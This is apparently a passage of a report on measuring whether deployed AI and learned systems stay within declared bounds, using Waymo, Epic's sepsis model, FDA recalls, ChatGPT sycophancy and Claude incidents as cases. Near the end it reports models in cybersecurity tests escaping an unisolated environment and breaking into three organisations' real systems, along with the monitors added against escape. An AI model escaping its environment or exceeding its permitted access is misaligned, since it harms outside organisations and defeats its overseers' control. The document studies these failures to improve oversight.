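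The sample for estimating s is often small. Staff found only 20 misleading answers, so the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 68% to 99%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that evaluators can get shorter intervals by choosing how many answers of each type to label. For instance, the shop could have staff check more of the answers that the grader marked, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Staff would still have to check unmarked answers, because those include the errors that the grader missed.

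### Simulated changes and immediate labels

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the change themselves by adding fog or noise, choosing harder questions, or drawing cases from another American state. They knew when the change happened, so they could measure the detection delay exactly. But the changes were often abrupt or followed a set schedule. A hospital is more likely to see several small changes at once, such as a few new patients, a scanner update and a revised guideline, with no clear starting date. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay grows as the rise in error gets smaller, so gradual deterioration takes the longest to detect.

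The researchers also had the correct labels in advance and could supply them to the monitor without delay. The guarantees about false alarms don't cover labeling errors, so even a perfectly designed sequential test won't detect the model's misses when the radiologists miss the same findings.

Few of the monitors have run for long in real organisations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, itself a simulated feasibility study, cites only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation. The published detection delays are usually averages over dozens or hundreds of simulated runs, and a hospital with a single deployment may wait much longer than the average.

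## Measured behaviour of deployed systems

Some learned systems have been in use long enough for researchers to count what went wrong. Because the inputs come from real use, the researchers don't have to assume that a simulated change resembles a real one. But they still have to decide which events to count, what to divide the count by and what to compare the result with, and each choice can change the answer considerably.

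### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
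|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's data, because the human benchmark draws on billions of miles of driving. The published reductions imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the reductions imply about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, and the interval is 85% to 99%.

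The benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven. Waymo's analysts keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. The benchmark varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The mileage records are annual averages, so the analysts can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

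The analysts also correct for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, by dividing the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

Comparing crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet that drove exactly like people would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

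Waymo supplies much of the data itself. It must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which can investigate inconsistent reports. But the mileage comes from the company's public website, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) notes. An error in it would change every Waymo rate by the same factor. Waymo requests police reports to identify serious injuries, and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the serious-crash rate would double and the reduction would fall to about 90%.

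That peer-reviewed comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The overall reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80% after 7.1 million miles, and the latest figure is 82%. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. In the latest data, Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with the 169 predicted by the benchmark.

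### A different way to count the same crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the automated-vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding the human crashes missing from police records. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The researchers merged 1,692 reports to NHTSA into 977 incidents, read the descriptions, and dropped about a quarter, such as those on private property or with a human driving. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736. At least two of the three had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

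The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

This method needs no estimate of unreported human crashes, but it depends on judgement, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. Counting every "maybe" as a reportable crash makes Waymo's record look worse. Both methods rely on Waymo's mileage, but their other weak points are very different. Since both show a large reduction, neither of those weak points is likely to explain it.

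Comparisons based on fewer crashes are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure comes from two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, based on three crashes. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be far lower or far higher than the human rate.

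Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so empty seats rather than better driving may explain part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

No such comparison exists for Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 of its driverless crashes as possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage data. No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, and companies other than Waymo release very little or none.

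### What a low crash rate leaves open

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles to show a difference. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had two, the difference could still be luck, since a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Very low failure rates are impractical to test for the same reason, because testing them takes too many miles.

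The figures also combine all the software versions Waymo has used. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and then drove 5 million miles. It would add three or four crashes to a total of about 183, barely changing the overall rate. Waymo therefore relies on separate checks before each release, and describes the crash data as validation after the fact. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a crash rate below the benchmark "does not mean" that a deployment is safe, because the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

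A low crash rate doesn't show that a fleet stays within its declared bounds, because most violations don't lead to a crash. Suppose an operator promises that its cars never pass a school bus that has stopped to let children off. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures somebody, a fleet could make 1,000 illegal passes and expect only 0.1 injury crashes. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, despite the company's low crash rate. The same applies to input bounds, since a car that drives through fog it was supposed to avoid will usually arrive without crashing.

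A car can also crash without violating any bound. In the insurers' data, 28 of the 64 Waymo cars were standing still before the crash, and Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 cases. To find out whether the cars keep a particular bound, the operator has to count both the violations and the occasions on which one was possible. For the school-bus rule, this means dividing illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses, not by miles.

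### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that makes electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In other settings, it was less accurate than Epic had reported.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

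Much of the disagreement was about ground truth. A researcher on the study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, taken from billing codes (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Billing codes record what the hospital charged for, which is a poor guide to when a patient became ill. A supplier and a hospital can therefore get very different accuracy figures for the same model, even if both calculate correctly. Accuracy also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

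In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after it went live. They ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the measurements broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

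To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
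| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The thresholds differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each institution validate the model on its own patients. Even at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

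The last column matters when setting a rate bound from these results. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The model gave no usable warning for these patients. Counting them as misses would lower Michigan's share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%. A declared bound has to specify which of these two rates it limits.

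Live use also complicates the ground truth, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The model could then help produce the label used to confirm its own alert. Wong and colleagues partly addressed this by using only scores from before the doctors' first orders, and the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

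The better version has not replaced the old one everywhere. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Recalls and problem reports

For most medical models, the public evidence after sale consists of recalls and reports of problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, traced 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched an FDA database of problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

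The search found nothing in either database for 826 devices (91%). Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of them, slightly more than half of all the recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, but an empty record is weak evidence that a device works as declared.

The number of recalls depends on how researchers count. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. They counted 182 recall events, treating each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and 43.4% of all events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

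Both studies examine whether devices clinically tested before sale are recalled less often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues have weaker evidence. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment for other features, the clearest remaining difference was for devices with missing study information, whose recall risk was 1.39 times as high (interval 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference). Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls, because companies that test may differ in other ways.

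Many recalls may have little to do with a learned model. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Hardware can overheat or break, and people notice when it does. If the scan model misses an urgent scan, the radiologist who reads it later may handle the case without reporting the miss. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of recalls and problem reports for AI devices than for other devices cleared by the same route. That could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see.

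None of these databases records how often hospitals used a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Better evidence is rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 article, puts the share tested for benefit to patients at about 0.2%. A device's performance could still be measured accurately after sale without such a trial. But together with the 91% of devices that have no entry in either safety database, the finding suggests that the public has no data on how the great majority of cleared devices perform in real use.

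### Accuracy after deployment

Accuracy measured in daily hospital use also depends on which scans are counted. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* followed software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity was 84.6% in an initial analysis and 90.9% in a later one. Both figures exclude scans that the software failed to process, 13 of 59 at first and 6 of 46 later. If clots were as common in those scans and were counted as misses, the sensitivities would be about 66% and 79%. A radiologist gets no alert whether the software misses a clot or fails to process the scan, so a hospital that relies on the software should probably use the lower figures. The samples are too small to show that the software improved.

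Even with its new thresholds, the breast-screening software described earlier recommended further tests for more women than the first human reader did, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The first reader recommended them for 4.7% of women at each of the two services.

Longer records are less common. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. According to the paper, drift may be greater in health systems with more varied patients or faster-changing practices. *From model failure to system harm* describes a national model at the same administration whose false positives increased over time, while the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell. An annual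 check of the AUROC could miss this change, even though staff would have more false alarms to handle.

### What organisations log

An organisation can calculate such rates only if it has kept the right data. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often consists of informal feedback from users, audits of past cases and reports of harm. Informal feedback is particularly poor for estimating a miss rate, because users notice false alarms more readily than misses.

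*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on monitoring, including 36 from outside the academic literature, such as company blogs. It reports that organisations use drift as a stand-in for accuracy when they lack ground truth. It finds that methods for tracking performance and drift are more mature than those for fairness and other aspects of responsible use, and that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face. The review covers what people write about monitoring, which may differ from what most organisations do.

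*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. The projects made 5,733 calls to responsible-AI libraries, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The developers did not log the resulting measures, such as differences in outcomes between groups, so an auditor who arrived a year later would find no record of them.

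The projects are public and already use such tools, so they don't represent companies in general. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about which measures to log, but only 22 people (0.8% of those invited) answered. That many responses is enough to collect suggestions but not to estimate how common any practice is.

The online shop would need to log every conversation, the version of the agent, each refund request, the check's decision and the amount paid. It could then count payments above $200 to see whether the bound held, and attempts to exceed $200 to see how much it relies on the check. If the shop logged only completed payments, it would not notice a new version of the agent that tried to overpay ten times as often.

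To measure misleading answers, the shop also needs staff to judge a random sample, using the same definition of "misleading" before and after release. Suppose staff found 5 misleading answers in 1,000 test conversations and 15 in 1,000 live ones. If the true rates were equal, the 20 errors would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time, so the live rate is probably higher. But if staff had become stricter between the two samples, the shop would have the same problem as Epic and its critics, and could not tell how much of the increase came from the agent.

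## Cases in which approved systems went outside their bounds

Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses while the company's crash rate was far below the human benchmark. Waymo and federal investigators have documented how this happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar accounts of their own failures. In each case, people had approved a system for use and wrongly believed it was within its bounds.

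### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. This requirement is an output bound, so illegally passing a bus even once violates it.

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The feature could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. Testing the feature or the new predictions alone could easily have missed this, because the behaviour appeared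 only when the two were combined. The report doesn't mention any school-bus test that the August release had to pass.

The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own field monitoring. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus as children got off. A media report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, bus drivers had reported nothing. The school district's police reviewed video from the buses only after the news from Atlanta, they said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They found 19 illegal passes between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving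 Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 passes are not among them. Those seven may have had another cause or may not have led to a citation by then.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo validated a fix, successfully according to the recall report, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 November and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Austin ISD, the school district, complained in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had occurred after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-run hours, and Waymo declined. The last of the five violations came on or before 14 November,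 when some cars may not yet have had the fix, so the violations don't show that it failed.

Four days later, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, but the law prohibits passing a stopped school bus regardless of how often other drivers do it.

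The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's fix had dealt with a wrong prediction by the software, whereas here the car relied on a wrong answer from a person. Removing one cause was therefore not enough to show that the cars would stay within the bound.

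The federal investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB have not yet produced a finding. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This alone doesn't show that the fix made no difference, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before it, and the cars have driven for much longer since. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

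Better evidence would start with the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). If Waymo had tracked illegal passes per encounter for each software version, it could have compared the August release with the previous one while only part of the fleet had the new version. After the fix, 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass would have shown with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass at most one in 1,000 stopped buses. "No citations since March" can't establish such a limit, because it leaves out the number of encounters and the share that a camera recorded. That share should be high in Austin, since the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. Regular checks of that video could have revealed the violations within days.

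### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. A former OpenAI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that it has an entire section against sycophancy. A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. People could hold OpenAI to this standard, but nobody had turned it into a measurable limit.

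In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and on safety evaluations, which mostly covered misuse and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts talked to it, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

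The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The A/B test judged the result by the same kind of feedback, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on it.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI was monitoring their feedback and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but 500 million people use ChatGPT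 each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people had probably received such answers by then.

OpenAI then changed its release criteria. Before the incident, it had used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It now committed to treating these problems, and problems with reliability and personality, as reasons to block a release based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned early trials with volunteers for some releases. OpenAI did not announce a maximum rate of sycophantic answers, so the decision still depends on how its managers weigh the results.

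A simple comparison before release might have caught the problem. Suppose testers wrote 400 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan and asks for an opinion. If the old version endorsed 20 of the plans (5%) and the new one endorsed 60 (15%), the difference would be nearly five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The test would take little effort, but someone had to decide in advance that endorsing a bad plan counted as an error.

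### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) states the bound as an equivalence standard, under which users should get answers of the same quality whichever chip handles the request. Before releasing a change to all users, engineers ordinarily run benchmarks and safety evaluations, check some answers by hand, and deploy the change to a small group.

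In August 2025 the models stayed the same, but three faults in the surrounding software made some of their answers worse:

- From 5 August, the system sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how it distributed work made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
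- In late August, engineers replaced some code that selects the next token. They removed an earlier workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a different fault, which could make the system discard the most probable token.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from ordinary grumbling and opened an investigation only late in the month. It corrected the first fault on 4 September, after 30 days, though the correction took longer to reach all platforms. In its public notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited users' reports with helping to isolate the faults.

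Anthropic says the damage was hard to see in benchmark scores because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Averaging also hides a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the model solves 80% of benchmark questions normally and 70% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall score falls by only 0.08 percentage points. Engineers would need about two million questions from before the fault began and two million from after for that drop to be twice its standard error. If they tested the two groups of servers separately, they would need about 150 questions on each.

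In response to these faults, Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, has developed more sensitive tests for telling a working implementation from a broken one, and checks for unexpected characters before deployment. A more direct test of equivalence would be to give the same input to a live server and a trusted reference version, then compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. However, the third fault came and went depending on how many requests the chip processed together and whether debugging tools were switched on, so a comparison on a lightly loaded test machine could have missed it.

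Anthropic's privacy rules caused a further delay. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, so the engineers often couldn't look at the answers people were complaining about. An organisation with similar rules needs automatic measurements that don't require anyone to read conversations.

### Security tests that were not isolated

Anthropic gives its models fictional targets to test how well the models can attack computer systems. In this case, the bound was that the test environment should have no internet connection. This bound mattered more than usual because the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers.

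The bound on internet access had barely been checked. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that it was open. The models' instructions stated that they had no access. This only repeated the assumption, but anyone reading it could have taken it as confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

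In six test runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April 2026. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By 24 July, about three months after the first incident, it had identified all three. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach then had not noticed anything. A fourth incident, described earlier, was found later during preparations for METR's outside review. Anthropic has since given METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an independent investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

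Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Before resuming them, it added an automatic monitor that stops a run and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to verifying the isolation before every evaluation. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access can be false. When Anthropic searched recent internal tests, it found other configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

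The easiest way to get evidence earlier would have been to try connecting to an outside address from inside the environment before the first run. A successful connection would have shown that the bound was false before any model was involved. Someone could still open a connection later, so the testers would also need an alarm on network traffic. The transcripts had contained the evidence for three months, and Anthropic found it in a day once it looked. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

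### Who found the violations

| Violation | Who found it | Time to discovery | What the organisation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's August release | Waymo's field monitoring; separately, the media and the school district | About a week after wide deployment | Illegal passes, after release |
| Waymo's pass on 12 January | The school district had reported it by 14 January | Two days at most | Waymo has not said |
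| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Users, then OpenAI staff reading their feedback | Three days | Users' approval |
| Faults in serving Claude | Users | More than three weeks until an investigation | Average benchmark scores |
| Connected test environment | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months | A sample of transcripts |

In the table, only Waymo's internal monitoring found a violation without a prompt from outside. Outsiders still found many more violations, and the federal investigation began with a media report. OpenAI monitored its update after release, but much of its evidence came from users' complaints.

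Nobody measured sycophancy before the GPT-4o release or checked whether the test environment was isolated. Anthropic measured the quality of Claude's answers, but its tests were too coarse to detect the faults that occurred. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a company deceived its assessors, as the implant maker PIP did. The staff were mostly looking at good results that measured something other than whether the system stayed within its bounds.

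How soon people noticed a problem depended partly on what they could see. A ChatGPT user can recognise absurd praise at once. A user who gets a poor answer from Claude can't tell whether a server fault or an ordinary mistake caused it, and the organisations whose systems the models entered saw nothing. The hospital's scan model is more like the last two cases, so the hospital can't expect complaints to reveal a bad update within three days.

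These cases can't show how common such failures are. They are public because somebody found the violation and a company or regulator then wrote about it. An organisation that never searches its records won't find incidents to report. The delays in the table probably understate the usual delay, because the table omits violations that nobody has discovered yet.

Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the releases that went well, which is rarely available. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were sound, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad updates would run from 0.5% to 72%. But OpenAI released those four without a test for sycophancy, so it is uncertain whether they were sound.

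Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same test and hit the same organisation, so they are far from independent. The figure also counts only runs in which a model used the open internet connection to break into something, so it doesn't show how many test environments were connected by mistake.

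## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Anthropic's staff believed their test environment was isolated but had barely checked. People who write an assurance case have to ask what evidence supports each claim they rely on.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require such cases.

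### From a top claim down to the evidence

An assurance case splits a top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, then splits those until evidence can support each one directly. The online shop's top claim might be that its agent never refunds more than $200 on an order. This follows from three sub-claims: the agent can pay out money only through the refund function, the function refuses any payment that would take an order's total above $200, and the order history it reads is complete. The shop can support these with the agent's permission list, test results for the function, and a comparison of the order history with the bank's records. A reader can check the argument without knowing anything about language models.

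A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may concern a claim (the agent can also issue vouchers), a piece of evidence (the testers ran an older version of the function) or a step in the reasoning (two simultaneous requests could both read the history before either payment appears in it). The shop can fix the problem, add evidence, narrow the claim, or record the defeater as a doubt it accepts. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They also want people to argue against the case before anyone relies on it.

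### The York method for learned components

Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. It has six stages, shown here for the scan model:

1. The team defines the model's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to, including how long an unflagged scan may wait.
2. It turns the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model. "Urgent patients get a prompt reading" becomes a maximum miss rate, perhaps for each scanner.
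3. It sets requirements for the training, validation and test data, and shows that the data meet them. Too few scans from the old machine would count as a gap in the model's specification.
4. It explains how it trained the model and why it chose this version.
5. It verifies the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. It shows that the model still meets the system's requirements once it is installed, with the hospital's own scanners, network and staff.

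For each stage, AMLAS supplies an argument template with blanks to fill in. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. The team also has to return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. If verification shows that the model misses urgent findings in rotated patients, the team may need to add a requirement in stage 2 and more data in stage 3.

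AMLAS is mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits the scan model better than the shop's agent. Most of the evidence about how the model behaves comes from the last two stages, so a team could complete the first four templates perfectly for a model that misses one urgent scan in ten.

### How much people need to understand

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can justify a claim of extreme reliability only if they understand almost completely how the critical parts of a system work. For conventional software, engineers show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program does no harm. A learned model has no full specification to check it against, and nobody can list everything else its parameters might do.

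Their numerical argument starts with a system that has run for n hours without a failure. With no other information, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50%. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours. Then 10,000 hours of failure-free tests could justify running all copies for a combined 100,000 hours in the first year, and experience from that year could justify the next. But nearly all of this confidence comes from the engineers' initial confidence, because a system with a 95% chance of being faultless has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even before anyone tests it.

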